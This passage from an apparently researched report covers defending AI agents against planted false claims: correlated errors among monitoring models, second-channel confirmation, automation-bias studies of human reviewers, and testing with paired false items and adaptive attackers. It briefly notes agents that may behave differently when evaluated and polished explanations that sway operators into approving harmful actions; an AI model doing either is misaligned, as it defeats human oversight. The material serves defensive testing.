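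Confirming every request would take too long. An office that handles 200 requests a day would need nearly 17 hours to check them all at five minutes each. If only ten involve money, safety or something hard to undo, checking those would take 50 minutes.

The agencies also suggest running several agents that check each other's outputs. This is a much weaker test of a claim if all the agents read the same report. NIST warns that models used to detect attacks may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both. But if the second check misses 80% of the claims that got past the first, 8% will get past both, compared with 10% for the first check alone.

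A second channel used to confirm a claim can be compromised too. An intruder who reads a company's email can answer a confirmation request sent by email, so a phone call to a known number is safer. A state running a deception through several channels may also control the second one. Some claims have no second channel, and trying to confirm an informant's report could expose the informant.

### Human review and over-reliance

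The six agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and to review any request to delete logs. OWASP's list for agents describes how human approval can fail when "confident, polished explanations" lead operators to approve harmful actions. OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation recommends training reviewers not to rely too much on the model. None of these documents reports how many errors reviewers catch.

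Experiments with other kinds of AI advice give some idea of how wrong suggestions affect people's judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

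| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right after a wrong suggestion. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy might never notice this problem. If the system gave wrong advice in 2% of cases, that group's overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 82% + 0.02 × 46%, or about 81%, compared with 82% if the advice were always right.

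Officials do not always defer to a computer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. The result also doesn't show that officials would notice bad advice, since people can trust a human expert too much.

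Neither study involved a language model or an adversary. A planted falsehood may be harder to catch than a wrong suggestion about a mammogram, because the radiologists could see the image. An official who reviews a summary of the bridge report can rely only on what the inspector wrote, so reading the original report wouldn't help. The security professionals in Ranade and colleagues' test also had only the text to judge by, and they accepted most of the fakes.

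Having a reviewer therefore matters less than what the reviewer knows. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI. A reviewer is more likely to have information the model lacks if the screen shows the gate log next to the summary and names whoever made each claim.

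Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's, so that the model can't influence it. Because this loses most of the time the model would save, it suits a random sample of cases or the few with the highest stakes.

### How to test a system before relying on it

Published scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular office. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Wei and colleagues call for replacing fixed accuracy scores with risk evaluations that take budgets into account. An organization that deploys a system should run its own test of the whole system, including the tools, fixed rules and reviewers.

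The test material should pair each false item with a true one that has the same format, kind of sender and urgency, so that a system cannot do well by rejecting everything urgent. The records that the system can check must also differ between the two items. For example, if the test includes a false inspection report, the simulated gate log should show that nobody came. Otherwise, checking the log will not help the system. Some pairs should have no such record, and the system should refer those cases to a person.

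Testers should count both harmful actions and unfinished legitimate work, then adjust both counts for the expected share of false items. For example, an agency might compare two systems on equal numbers of true and false items, but expect 1% of the 10,000 items it handles each month to be false.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False items acted on in the test | 10% | 2% |
| True items left undone in the test | 5% | 12% |
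| Correct outcomes in the test | 92.5% | 93% |
| Harmful actions a month | 10 | 2 |
| Legitimate tasks left undone a month | 495 | 1,188 |

System B looks slightly better in the test. Each month in use, it would prevent eight harmful actions and leave 693 more legitimate tasks undone, or about 87 for each harmful action prevented. If staff need five minutes to finish each task by hand, B is the better choice only if the average harmful action does the agency more harm than losing about seven hours of staff time.

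The test also needs to include types of attack that nobody used to tune the system. For example, a team could tune it on forged approvals and false payment notices, and keep false schedule changes for the final test. A test on familiar attacks alone would have missed the main weakness of Canale's detection software.

Passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who keeps trying. If a system resists all 300 false items in a test, its true failure rate is probably below 1% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of items). But at a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers can do with more time, resources or luck. The final test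 should therefore include an adaptive attacker who sees only what a real one would see, and testers should report the attacker's success rate after one, ten and fifty attempts.

Testing has to continue after deployment, because a new model, prompt or tool can change the results. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. One way to address this is to add a few known false items to the live queue each month, with software ready to block any action that follows. This would also show how many falsehoods the human reviewers catch.
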